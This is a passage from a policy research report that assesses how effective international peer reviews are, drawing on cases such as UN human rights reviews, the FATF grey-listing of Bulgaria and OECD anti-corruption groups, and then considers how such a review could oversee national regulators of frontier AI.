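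Some governments may have moved a planned amnesty into the year of their review. In October 2013, for example, Israel's delegation announced at its review that Israel would release a group of Palestinian prisoners that night. Israel had already agreed to release prisoners as a confidence-building measure towards the Palestinians, so the review probably influenced the announcement more than the release. The number of amnesties does not clearly dip in the years before and after a review, but amnesties are so rare that a small dip would be hard to detect.

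The lottery was also incomplete, because the date for 56 states depended on when their Council terms ended. When Schmidt allowed for this in a stricter test, the result for amnesties held up, but the results for prosecutions and truth commissions were less secure.

Reviews had no detectable effect on torture or political killings. A president can free prisoners in a day, but abuse by badly trained police or by security services that hide their conduct from ministers will continue for some time even if the president wants it to stop.

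### Evidence of backlash

If Snyder is right that criticism from outsiders provokes resistance, shaming could be counterproductive. A leader can present a critical report as an attack on the nation, and voters who dislike foreign interference may then support the leader more. Schmidt cites several statistical studies that found criticism either had no effect on human rights abuses or made them worse. But foreigners tend to criticise governments that are already abusive, some of which would have become worse anyway.

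The lottery deals with this problem too, and Schmidt found no sign that reviews worsened abuse or reduced the space for civil society. This is good evidence against a general backlash to the UN's reviews, but weaker evidence about shaming in general, because the reviews include much praise from friendly states. An average of zero can also hide improvement in some countries and deterioration in others. The study also did not measure leaders' popularity, which foreign criticism is supposed to increase.

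Individual cases are hard to interpret. Schmidt writes that Equatorial Guinea responded to its review by arresting gay and transgender activists, but the evidence is a US State Department document whose title is phrased as a question about whether the two were connected.

The other cases contain more defiance than backlash. President Mbeki dismissed the African reviewers' warning about xenophobia, and the US has refused to attend its UN review, but neither reaction shows that criticism made policy worse. Romania comes closer to backlash, since politicians there used the dispute over Schengen entry to dismiss the Commission's criticism. Their resentment arose because other states had attached a penalty to the reports, so material penalties, like criticism, can provoke resistance.

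### Bulgaria under two kinds of review

In 2023 Bulgaria moved from the Commission's monitoring to the FATF's grey list within six weeks. Comparing Bulgaria across the two periods controls for many differences between countries, such as legal traditions and history.

| | EU monitoring | Grey-listing |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2007 to September 2023 | 27 October 2023 to 30 October 2026 |
| Tasks | Six benchmarks on the judiciary, corruption and organised crime | Ten items on money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons |
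| Time until reviewers were broadly satisfied | Nearly 13 years | Under three years |
| Main cost of a bad result | Criticism, alongside separate suspensions of EU funds | Expected trouble with foreign banks |

The FATF's tasks were more specific. FATF (2023) asked Bulgaria, among other things, to supervise currency exchanges and estate agents according to risk, keep its register of companies' real owners accurate, and finish an automated system for deciding which suspicious transactions to examine first. It also asked for better investigations and prosecutions of money laundering, including cases involving large-scale corruption and organised crime, two subjects the Commission had monitored since 2007.

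After two years, Bulgaria had completed seven of the ten items. The remaining three included those investigations and prosecutions, and FATF noted in October 2025 that all of Bulgaria's deadlines had expired. In June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete, and after a visit it removed Bulgaria from the list. The statement announcing the removals, published a year after FATF noted the expired deadlines, nevertheless credited the countries with finishing "within agreed timeframes", as The Tribune carried it.

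Bulgaria made its quickest progress on rules, registers and supervision, while the task that most resembled the Commission's benchmarks was among the last. It had struggled for years to convict powerful people, and this remained difficult while it was on the grey list.

Much of the evidence of success also concerns implementation. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe committee that assesses Bulgaria against the FATF's standards, rated the country compliant or largely compliant with all 40 recommendations, according to the Council of Europe's *Bulgaria has improved its legal framework to prevent money laundering* (2026). The Sofia Globe's *MONEYVAL* reported that eight of these ratings had improved in the previous year. The ratings cover the legal framework, and the main evidence that practice also improved is the FATF's assessment of prosecutions.

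The FATF's own procedure offers a fairer comparison, because the tasks stay much the same. MONEYVAL's assessors visited Bulgaria in September 2021, and the committee adopted their report in May 2022. When the FATF listed Bulgaria 17 months later, it credited the country with progress only on international cooperation. Ten technical ratings then rose by May 2024, according to FATF's *Bulgaria*, and the country completed the whole plan by 2026. This suggests that listing had some effect beyond that of criticism, though some of the laws behind the early upgrades were probably already under way when the FATF acted.

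### Other reasons for Bulgaria's reforms

The narrower tasks alone could explain much of the difference in speed. A government can order an agency to inspect currency exchanges, but convicting ministers depends on independent judges. Bulgaria may also have benefited from skills its officials gained during 16 years of EU monitoring.

The bid to join the euro is a second explanation. Bulgaria had made commitments on money laundering as part of its preparations, and in June 2025 ECB (2025) reported that the main remaining shortcomings concerned these commitments. The fastest reported progress came at about the same time. In autumn 2025 the justice minister, Georgi Georgiev, said the government had completed 22 of 25 measures in the previous eight months, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Could Be Removed from the FATF Money Laundering Grey List*. He had an interest in crediting his own government,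 and the upgrades of May 2024 show that some of the work was older. Even so, a burst of reform more than a year after the listing looks less like a reaction to the listing itself.

The euro can't fully explain the reforms, however. The European Commission's *Bulgaria meets criteria to join the euro area on 1 January 2026* (2025) declared the country ready while it was still on the grey list. Bulgaria completed its last three items after that decision, although reform should have slowed once entry was secure if the euro had been the only incentive. Croatia had already adopted the euro when the FATF listed it in June 2023, and it left the list in two years.

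EU recovery funds gave Bulgaria another reason to do some of the work that the FATF required. The EU pays out the money as Bulgaria completes agreed reforms, one of which was called "Strengthening the anti-money laundering framework", according to the Council of the EU.

The funds also provide a test of material costs on a subject closer to the old benchmarks. In 2025 Bulgaria requested €653 million, and the Commission found that it had met 58 of 59 targets, as BNT's *EC confirms withholding part of Bulgaria’s Recovery Plan payment* reported. The Commission withheld €214.5 million over the unmet target, reform of the anti-corruption commission, according to Novinite's *+€438.6 Million*. In December it withheld another €152.9 million, partly over the same body and partly over the accountability of the Prosecutor General, according to BNR's *EU withholds 9.45% of Bulgaria's third RRP payment*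 (2025). A law setting up a politically independent anti-corruption body later entered into force, and the Commission judged that target met.

Bulgaria already had an anti-corruption commission, but the complaint was that it lacked independence. Years of critical reports had not produced an independent one, so the money probably mattered. However, Bulgaria also changed governments at around this time, and a new law is only the first step.

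It is less clear that banks penalized Bulgaria. When the FATF listed the country, Fojcik (2023) reported that Bulgarian banks could face more scrutiny and higher costs. BNT's *Prime Minister Radev* reports that on the day Bulgaria was removed from the list, Prime Minister Rumen Radev said foreign banks had all too often refused Bulgarians' payments, but he was announcing a political success and gave no figures. Long-term interest rates averaged 3.9% in the year to April 2025, below the 5.1% limit for joining the euro, so investors were still willing to lend to the government on good terms. However, the prospect of joining the euro may have kept rates down, and banks can delay transfers without affecting bond prices.

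### The cases side by side

For each case, the table gives the best-supported mechanism and the furthest outcome for which there is reasonable evidence. The last column grades the evidence that the review, or the pressure attached to it, contributed to that outcome.

| Case | Best-supported mechanism | Outcome reached | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD bribery reviews | Domestic empowerment, usually after a scandal | Implementation; compliance in some countries | Moderate for the UK's law, weak for enforcement |
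| OECD education, aid and economic reviews | Domestic empowerment | Implementation | Weak |
| FATF grey list | Fear of market enforcement | Implementation; some compliance | Moderate for laws, disputed for financial harm |
| UN human rights review | Shaming or peer pressure | Compliance in single acts, such as prisoner releases | Strong for amnesties, but the effect is small |
| EU monitoring of Romania | Domestic empowerment | Compliance, later partly reversed | Moderate |
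| EU monitoring of Bulgaria | Conditionality, through suspended funds | Mostly implementation | Weak |
| African Peer Review Mechanism | Domestic empowerment | Implementation | Weak |
| Basel Committee reviews | Peer pressure and learning | Implementation | Moderate |
| Nuclear review missions to Japan | Domestic empowerment | Compliance, through new inspections | Moderate |
| Reactor closures for EU entry | Conditionality | Effectiveness, for eight reactors | Strong, but not due to peer review |

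Only the last row shows effectiveness, partly because researchers can see whether a reactor is running but can't count secret bribes. The row may also make conditionality look more effective than it is, because closing a reactor is much simpler than cleaning up a judiciary.

No row has socialization as its best-supported mechanism. This is weak evidence against it, because most of the studies cover changes over a few years and socialization should take longer. Domestic empowerment appears most often, but interviews favor it, because campaigners and officials who used a report are usually glad to say so, while a minister who gave in to foreign pressure has reason to deny it.

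### Whether every review needs allies inside the state

It is more useful to count as allies only people who wanted the reform before the review but lacked the power to get it, such as Japan's nuclear regulator, Romania's prosecutors and Uganda's women's rights campaigners. Someone inside the state always has to carry out a reform, so if every such person counted as an ally, every mechanism would depend on allies and the claim would explain nothing.

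Several successes did not need such people. China's bank regulator could correct its own rules. Lithuania closed its reactors despite strong public opposition. In the UN's reviews, the extra amnesties came mainly from countries whose courts place few limits on the executive, according to Schmidt. Campaigners in those countries have the least chance of using a recommendation in court, but a leader who wants to look better in Geneva can act alone. New prosecutions of officials, by contrast, also rose where courts were strongest.

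Allies therefore seem to matter most when a reform needs several institutions to cooperate for years. A leader acting alone can release prisoners or shut down a plant, but prosecuting corrupt politicians takes investigators, judges and a parliament that does not interfere with their work. Romania, unlike Bulgaria, had an independent office that could use the Commission's reports for this purpose.

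A material cost can also win support for reform from groups that never cared about the norm, such as the industry groups in Thailand and the Philippines that feared a listing. In Bulgaria, Radev presented removal from the grey list as good news for exporters, students abroad and families who receive money from relatives. Georgiev, by then out of office, credited the previous cabinet and thanked tax officials, prosecutors and the security agency, according to Fakti.bg's *Georgi Georgiev*. This competition for credit between rival politicians suggests that the reform had support. But businesses and families wanted their payments to go through, and they have less reason to press for money laundering prosecutions now that Bulgaria is off the list.

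## Design features associated with effective reviews

The designers of a review can decide how precise the standards are, who does the reviewing, whether the report is published, and what happens to a government that ignores it, but they can't give every country an independent prosecutor or a reforming minister. Most research on these choices relies on participants' opinions of a review, which are much easier to collect than evidence of whether it changed anything.

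### How participants rate their reviews

In *Fears of the Peers?*, Carraro, Conzelmann and colleagues compared eight peer reviews in the fields of corruption, sustainable development, economic policy and human rights. They surveyed participants online, interviewed secretariat staff and national officials, and observed some of the reviews.

The researchers wanted to explain why some reviews have more authority than others. They defined a review as having authority when participants regard its purpose, procedures and results as legitimate and behave accordingly. An official who respects a review may follow its recommendations because that seems right, or because other people take the findings seriously and press the government to act. Neither is likely if the review lacks authority. The researchers looked for explanations in the design of the review, the policy field and the organisation's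 membership.

Jongen, one of the four researchers, gives detailed scores for three anti-corruption reviews in *The authority of peer reviews among states in the global governance of corruption*. She approached 558 officials in 2015, and 272 replied. The scores below are averages on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is best.

| | OECD bribery group | Council of Europe group | UN anti-corruption review |
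|---|---|---|---|
| Members discuss each country's report | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewed state can block the report | No | No | Yes |
| Full report published | Always | With the state's consent | Not automatically |
| Country visit | Required | Required | Optional |
| System for following up recommendations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Peer pressure | 2.92 | 2.69 | 2.30 |
| Public pressure | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.10 |
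| Accurate picture of the country | 2.96 | 3.07 | 2.68 |
| Absence of political bias | 2.44 | 2.97 | 2.60 |
| Mutual learning | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.91 |
| Identifying needs for technical help | 2.44 | 2.34 | 2.85 |

Officials rated the UN review lowest on peer pressure and accuracy. The differences between reviews were moderate, and officials rating the same review often disagreed. Which review they were rating explains about 12% of the variation in answers on peer pressure and 5% on accuracy.

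Delegates blamed the UN review's weakness on the lack of joint discussion of individual countries and the lack of follow-up. One described its meetings as "just countries reading out statements". A delegate who attended both the OECD and UN reviews said that at the OECD you know you will have to report on what you have done, while at the UN "there will be a report with recommendations, but that's it".

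These explanations are plausible, but the scores cover only three reviews, too few to confirm each explanation separately. The UN review differs from the other two in at least four of the procedures in the table, and it has far more members and more diplomats at its meetings. Many European officials also took part in several reviews and judged the UN's against the others, whereas most African and Asia-Pacific states took part only in the UN's.

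In the survey, trust among delegates was about the same in the UN review, with 183 states, as in the OECD's group, with 43. This casts doubt on the common belief that small groups of similar countries trust one another more. Jongen suggests that trust was similar because anti-corruption specialists carry out the evaluations in all three reviews surveyed.

The OECD and Council of Europe groups work in much the same way, yet participants thought the OECD group was more politically biased, so procedure doesn't explain everything. Some attributed the perceived bias to the United States, which could send large delegations and prepare for meetings in detail. Several also said that American involvement helped the group put pressure on slow governments, so it may have made the review more forceful as well as making it seem less fair.

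### Closed meetings and published reports

Officials are more likely to admit a problem in a closed meeting, where a foreign colleague may be able to help and no journalists are present. But if the findings also stay secret, newspapers can't report them and domestic reformers can't quote them.

Carraro and Jongen (2018), in *Leaving the Doors Open or Keeping them Closed?*, examined the effects of transparency through a survey and 43 interviews on two UN reviews. The human rights review is public at every stage, while the anti-corruption review lets governments keep more of the process confidential. An earlier version of the study, *Keeping the Doors Open or Closed?*, explains that both are young UN procedures in sensitive fields, so comparing them holds some other influences constant. Participants' answers indicated that transparency increased pressure on states but reduced mutual learning.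 It also seemed unable to ensure that states were treated equally, although supporters of openness commonly argue that it does.

The two reviews differ in format as well as transparency. Diplomats in the human rights review each make one very short statement, so they would probably learn little from one another even in private. Part of the apparent harm to learning may therefore come from the format rather than transparency.

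The OECD's bribery group tries to encourage learning and also put pressure on states by discussing the draft in private and then publishing the report. Judging by Jongen's scores, this seems to work fairly well. Participants rated the group about as highly for learning as the more confidential UN anti-corruption review, and much more highly for pressure. Open meetings, rather than published reports, may be what discourages learning.

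Compulsory publication may also add less than campaigners expect. The Council of Europe needs the government's consent to publish, yet its group got the same score for public pressure as the OECD's. If most governments consent, requiring publication will matter mainly for governments with something to hide. Even a rule requiring publication needs someone to enforce it. *Peer Pressure and Peer Learning in Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (Turianskyi and Chisiza, 2018) reports that Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, suppressed the country's African peer review report while he chaired the leaders' Forum.

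When the discussion is closed, outsiders can't see who softened a criticism, even if the report is published. Delegates told Jongen that friendly or neighbouring states protected one another in the OECD's group, and several admitted doing so. But a private stage also gives governments time to correct faults, as members of the Basel Committee often did. If the published report lists those corrections, readers can still see what the reviewers found.

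### Letting governments control their own reviews

In the UN anti-corruption review, the reviewers and the government under review have to agree on the report's text, and some delegates suspected that governments could rewrite their own reports. This suspicion damages the review's authority whether or not any government does so.

Several African and Asia-Pacific delegates defended the UN procedure, arguing that governments would be more willing to carry out recommendations they had helped to write, and that fewer states would join if visits and publication were compulsory. This is a serious argument, since a strict review does nothing for countries that refuse to take part. Still, lenient rules don't guarantee attendance. UPR Info (2021) credited the non-binding recommendations of the UN's human rights review with encouraging states to participate, and cited 100% cooperation, but the United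 States has since stayed away twice.

Universal membership can also pressure designers to weaken a review. Participants at a 2017 workshop on the African mechanism discussed getting every African state to join and replacing the term "peer pressure" with "peer persuasion". Turianskyi and Chisiza thought compulsory membership would undermine the mechanism, because volunteering shows a government has chosen to reform.

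### Precise standards and consistent judgments

A precise standard makes it harder for a government to dispute a finding and for reviewers to favour their friends. When the Council of Europe's group reviewed a subject governed by non-binding rules, delegates disagreed about what counted as good performance and spent longer arguing over the minimum they should expect. The Basel Committee's reviewers, by contrast, could compare bank rules with a detailed text, and members corrected most of the differences the reviewers found.

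But precision can draw attention to what is easiest to specify, usually the law. One of Jongen's interviewees said that the UN's anti-corruption reports could describe a country's legal situation very accurately without revealing much about how well the country dealt with corruption.

Reviewers also need to apply the standard consistently. In the OECD and Council of Europe groups, a recommendation to one country sets a precedent for later reviews. A delegate may therefore oppose good advice to another government because his own could receive it next. Delegates whose countries have already received a recommendation partly counteract this in the full meeting by insisting that others receive it too.

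A secretariat can help by tracking precedents and keeping politics out of the choice of reviewers, as Iannantuoni and colleagues found in the OECD's aid reviews. But a secretariat is not enough by itself. The OECD also organises reviews of National Contact Points, the government offices that handle complaints about multinational companies. *Advancing and Strengthening the OECD National Contact Point Peer Review Process*, a report by Accountability Counsel, ICAR and OECD Watch that drew on 27 interviews, found that these reviews varied in important ways and that governments had carried out the recommendations incompletely and often ad hoc.

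Separate reviews of the same country can contradict one another too. In *The more the better?*, Carraro (2022) found few contradictions between the UN bodies that deal with torture, but noted that those few let governments choose which recommendations to follow. Leiden University's *When recommendations collide* warns that governments uncomfortable with scrutiny can also use contradictions to dismiss UN recommendations as optional or biased.

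Uniformity has a drawback because countries differ. Most participants in all three anti-corruption reviews thought the degree of uniformity was about right. Many in the OECD's group wanted more, while the Council of Europe's group had the largest share who thought there was too much.

### Experts, diplomats and the choice of reviewers

Prosecutors can question another country's prosecutors in more detail than career diplomats can. Jongen's interviewees complained that diplomats steered the UN's anti-corruption meetings towards procedure, often knew too little to ask critical questions, and didn't take what they learned back to the ministries that make policy. She concluded that the diplomats' presence helped explain the lack of pressure.

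The UN's human rights reviews seem to contradict this. Diplomats conduct them, yet participants told Carraro that the reviews were better at creating pressure than the UN's expert committees, which they preferred for learning and accuracy. The most likely explanation is that each human rights session concerns one named country, whose delegation has to sit and listen. The anti-corruption meetings have no such discussion, so they might create little pressure even if every participant were a prosecutor.

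Reviews that rely on pressure from governments can also seem unfair. In *A double-edged sword*, Carraro found that participants often considered the human rights review unfair to certain groups of states. The choice of reviewers also affects the advice. In *The Universal Periodic Review*, McMahon found that more democratic states in every region tended to make recommendations that called for more action.

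One solution is for experts to establish the facts and politicians to apply the pressure. Even with a good expert report, though, politicians need the time and inclination to use it for criticism. The African Peer Review Mechanism already divides the work this way, but its leaders mostly praised one another. In June 2006 they spent two hours each on Rwanda and Kenya, although Kenya's report was 301 pages long. In January 2017 they dealt with four countries in a single session.

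### Finding out what happens in practice

Reviewers can judge a law by reading it, but to learn whether the police enforce it, they usually need to visit the country and talk to people outside the government. In the UN's anti-corruption review, the government under review decides whether they may do either. One UN official told Jongen that when it came to information, "we are at the mercy of the state party under review".

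The UN review's lower accuracy score only indirectly supports making visits compulsory and using outside evidence. Several delegates said they had little idea how the reviewers reached their conclusions about other countries, so their scores may reflect the secrecy of the process rather than the accuracy of the reports.

Evidence from campaign groups, lawyers and businesses can also expose gaps in a government's account of itself. These groups have their own interests, so reviewers need to check their claims too. Some African and Asia-Pacific delegates were reluctant to give outsiders more access to the UN review, which suggests that giving outsiders a strong role could drive members away. SAIIA's *Lessons from multi-stakeholder initiatives* recommends a civil society desk at the African mechanism's secretariat. SAIIA has worked with the mechanism for years and its advice is reasonable, but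 untested.

A follow-up visit lets reviewers check whether a government has made the reforms it reports. The Financial Action Task Force requires one before it removes a country from its grey list. But a visit can come too early to check a reform, as it did for Japan's new nuclear inspections.

### Suspending members

The African mechanism has never penalised a member for ignoring its advice. Turianskyi and Chisiza compared it with two initiatives that suspend members, the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) and the Open Government Partnership. The EITI publishes what oil, gas and mining companies pay to governments and checks this against what the governments say they received. In the Open Government Partnership, each government writes an action plan every two years, and an independent researcher assesses its progress. Neither is purely a peer review, because campaign groups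 help to run both, and companies also take part in the EITI.

| | African Peer Review Mechanism | EITI | Open Government Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Almost all of government | Payments for oil, gas and minerals | Openness and public participation |
| Members in early 2018 | 37 countries | 51 countries | 70 countries and 15 local or regional governments |
| Strongest penalty | Undefined "measures", never used | Removal from the initiative | Inactive status |
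| Response to restrictions on campaign groups | No equivalent procedure described | A committee investigates | Groups can trigger an inquiry by letter |

Turianskyi and Chisiza concluded that the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) and the Open Government Partnership had succeeded in promoting learning and had applied pressure when necessary. Six EITI members were under suspension at the start of 2018. The Open Government Partnership made Azerbaijan an inactive member in May 2016, after three organisations complained about the government's treatment of campaign groups.

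Azerbaijan had a year to remove the restrictions. In June 2017 the partnership extended Azerbaijan's inactive status for another year, so the suspension had not yet led the government to lift them. It did serve another of its stated purposes, which was to protect the partnership's reputation.

Nigeria's EITI audits identified almost $10 billion in missing payments, mostly from the national oil company, and the government recovered $2 billion after the audits were published. The audits compared two sets of accounts, so the recovery is better evidence for precise standards and publication than for the threat of suspension.

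The comparison probably makes the two newer initiatives look better than they are, since payments are easier to check than how democratic a country is. Also, the US government's aid agency commissioned the study, and the United States helped found the Open Government Partnership. SAIIA's literature review, *Multi-stakeholder initiatives*, is more cautious. It found that the EITI had improved disclosure, but it found little evidence of better governance. It also found that the partnership's reforms had an ambiguous or mixed impact on access to information.

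There is better evidence for repeated reviews and milder forms of escalation than for suspension, mainly from what delegates told Jongen about the bribery group's repeat evaluations. The drawback is the administrative workload, which Conzelmann's *Peer reviews* describes as one of the main challenges for the OECD's reviews.

### Help for governments that lack capacity

The UN's anti-corruption review scored best at identifying what help a country needs, mainly because African delegates rated it highly. Western European delegates, whose countries rarely receive such help, rated it lower. One delegate said her country had carried out the review's recommendations with donor funding and the UN's assistance.

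Help doesn't work if a government doesn't want to change. Turianskyi and Chisiza warn that peer review is based on the assumption that most problems come from a lack of resources or capacity, which isn't true of every member.

Officials who want to learn from other countries may get little from a peer review report. The African reports describe each "best practice" in a page at most, which is too little detail for another country to copy it. The Open Government Partnership arranged direct exchanges instead. In 2014, for example, Mexico's information agency hosted Georgian officials, members of parliament and campaigners to show them how its access to information programme worked. Japan's nuclear inspectors similarly learned most from training in the United States.

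### Tested and untested features

None of these studies varied one feature of a review while keeping the rest the same. The table therefore separates evidence about what governments did, evidence about what participants thought, and advice.

| Feature | Best available support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Precise standards | Conduct: Basel members corrected their rules during reviews | Less attention to problems that are hard to specify |
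| Publication without a veto | Opinion: participants reported more pressure | Some states may not join |
| Repetition and graded escalation | Opinion, and individual cases such as the bribery group's | Heavy workload |
| Secretariat that secures consistency | A statistical test of how examiners were chosen, but not of the effect on governments | Less allowance for national differences |
| Expert reviewers | Opinion: better learning and accuracy | Less political weight |
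| Evidence from civil society | Mostly advice from practitioners | Resistance from some governments |
| Follow-up visits | Individual cases | Reviewers may approve a reform too early |
| Review of practice as well as law | Opinion: fuller picture of performance | Slower and more intrusive |
| Help with capacity | Opinion, mainly from countries that receive it | Wasted without political will |

Organisations could test some of these features without treating any member unfairly by drawing lots, as the UN did to set the order of its human rights reviews. For example, an organisation could use a lottery to decide which governments get a follow-up visit after one year and which after three, then compare what the two groups had done by the end of the second year.

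## What the record implies for international peer review of AI

In an international peer review of AI, officials from other states would examine how a government oversees its frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They would look for problems such as well-written laws that a regulator has too few staff or powers to apply, and they would publish recommendations. No organisation appears to run such a review as of late 2026.

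Model tests show what an AI system can do, and company audits show how a company manages its risks. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A peer reviewer would instead ask whether the government would find out if such an auditor were too lenient, and what it could do about it.

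### What governments already do together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the nearest thing to a group of peers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Most take part through a national AI safety or security institute.

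These institutes compare ways of testing models but don't assess one another. Their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises outside evaluators on tests that software can grade. It doesn't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks using tools), or how to interpret results. A government could follow all of the guidance without having any power over a developer.

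Some institutes also work in pairs. The UK and Australia have agreed to do joint research and exchange staff, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. Japan's nuclear inspectors learned most from training abroad, so staff exchanges may teach regulators more than a formal review would.

The OECD hosts a reporting framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. It began in February 2025 and is voluntary, according to UDLAP's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. It resembles the self-assessment that opens a peer review, except that AI developers write the reports and foreign governments do not question them.

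All 193 UN member states could join the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and a second session will follow in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The dialogue is a forum for discussion and has no procedure for examining individual countries.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also plan a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The two countries could learn from that exchange,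 but nothing they have announced would let either examine the other's regulators.

Outsiders have also begun to grade governments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses public searches to sort them into five tiers for their rules on AI agents. Like Transparency International's corruption index, this ranking does not require any government's consent.

### Proposals and the mechanisms they rely on

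The proposal closest to peer review is *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a 2023 paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. It describes a body under the G20 whose members would review one another's regulators. The body would rely on peer pressure and on businesses and investors to avoid countries that do badly. The paper cites Pakistan's experience on the FATF's grey list as evidence that they would, but researchers disagree about how much harm grey-listing does.

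Companies would also vote on the forum's standards. States would hold two-thirds of the votes and companies one-third, and each state's share would depend on how many qualifying AI companies it hosts. Suppose there are 20 states and 12 companies, with seven companies in one state, three in another and two in a third. The first state would have seven of the states' 29 votes, or about 16% of all votes. If companies vote equally, its seven companies would have another 19%. The state with the most to review and its companies would therefore together hold over a third of the votes on what reviewers check.

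*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies, checking whether each had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them. The proposal relied on conditionality, in that other states could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified states, or to export specialised chips to them.

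The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines and airports. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country's oversight falls short of the agency's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the US.

Governments are often reluctant to punish one another, because each would rather leave it to others. Trager and colleagues suggested that a state that refused to apply the trade restrictions should lose its own certification. They acknowledged that this arrangement could break down if a large market left. They also cited a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with enforcement linked to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. Selection may explain part of this result, since governments probably attach trade penalties to the goals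 they care about most.

Other proposals combine similar elements:

- *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also takes the FATF and the aviation agency as models, and adds help for governments that struggle to meet the standards. That would work through learning and capacity building.
- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency that would set standards, audit compliance and share the benefits of AI. Sharing could become conditionality if the agency withheld benefits from states that broke the rules.
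- NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) wants the UN dialogue to produce a common framework for evaluating frontier models. This would mainly support learning, and would give later reviewers a standard to use.
- OpenAI has backed a global body led by the US with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). As reported, its purpose is coordination, which would depend on learning and peer pressure.

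None of these proposals relies mainly on domestic empowerment, the mechanism that best explains most successful reviews. The reviewers' most likely domestic allies are the national institutes. The American one tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, and was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. If foreign reviewers told Congress that this was too little, or that the testing shouldn't depend on companies' goodwill, members who already thought so could quote them. This would probably achieve more than a diplomat's criticism in a closed meeting.

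### Scarce peers and thin standards

Only a few states host frontier developers. The US and China would be obvious choices to review each other, but each would suspect the other's reviewers of looking for secrets. Trager and colleagues expected this problem, noting that the major powers share an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, while their interests in AI regulation diverge more.

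States without frontier developers can supply reviewers, just as countries without reactors help review nuclear safety. But the reviewers need technical knowledge, which is also scarce. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities, the British institute was the only government body outside the US to get access for safety testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Germany decided only in June 2026 to create an institute, and *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch 2026) reported that the institute's mandate was still unsettled.

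A club of friendly governments would share information more readily, but it would leave out China, and its members might go easy on one another, as friendly states do in the UN's human rights reviews.

The reviewers would also have little to measure a government against. Countries disagree on basic definitions and what their rules should cover, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Singapore has proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, but such standards usually take years to approve, as IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) notes. AI oversight has no equivalent of the detailed text that the Basel Committee's reviewers work from.

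National systems are still changing too, so a review could be out of date by the time it appears. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If that is right, reviewers couldn't judge whether the government applied them consistently. The White House was also considering a new oversight body, according to CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Google has proposed that companies submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.

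### Secrecy and speed

Governments often don't publish their rules on national security. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and security because an outsider can't distinguish a secret rule from a missing one. A ranking based on public searches can't distinguish the two either. Peer reviewers could ask for a confidential briefing, but readers of their report would then have to take the conclusion on trust.

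Reviewers can reduce the risk of leaks by examining the regulator rather than the company's technology. They could check whether officials received a model's test results and how those officials responded, without learning how the company built the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency restricts national intelligence to a few staff who sign nondisclosure agreements, and AI reviewers could do the same. Trager and colleagues thought such measures would help but would not persuade states to share everything.

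Existing review cycles are also slow, often lasting four years or more. The British institute was less than three years old when The Indian Express described it as a blueprint for other governments, so a five-year cycle might not have reviewed it by then. However, a regulator's legal powers and staffing change more slowly than AI models do, so a review every two years, with an extra one possible after a serious incident, might be frequent enough.

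### Who would act as the banks do

A country that does badly in an FATF review fears that foreign banks will delay its payments. In aviation and shipping, regulators of large markets can turn away aircraft, and ports can detain ships. AI services cross borders online, and Trager and colleagues conceded that software is harder to control than physical goods.

Governments, insurers, investors or business customers could in principle avoid AI from a country that received a poor review, but this pressure would be strongest against states with no frontier developers, where a review has the least to achieve. The states whose oversight matters most are also large markets and major suppliers of AI. An American ban badly hurts a small country's airline, which needs to land in the US. If that country banned American AI, its own businesses would lose tools they use every day, and the US would hardly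 be affected.

### A procedure governments could try

A few volunteer states could begin by reviewing whether their governments learn about serious AI incidents in time to act. The US–China channel will also need both governments to learn of incidents in time. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests a reporting deadline of about 72 hours and a common definition of such incidents, including cyberattacks carried out by an AI system on its own.

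| Step | What happens | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Volunteers define a serious incident and agree about ten questions on powers, staff and deadlines | They choose questions they can already answer well |
| Reviewers | A small secretariat picks four AI specialists and one aviation or nuclear regulator | Too few people qualify, or allies go easy |
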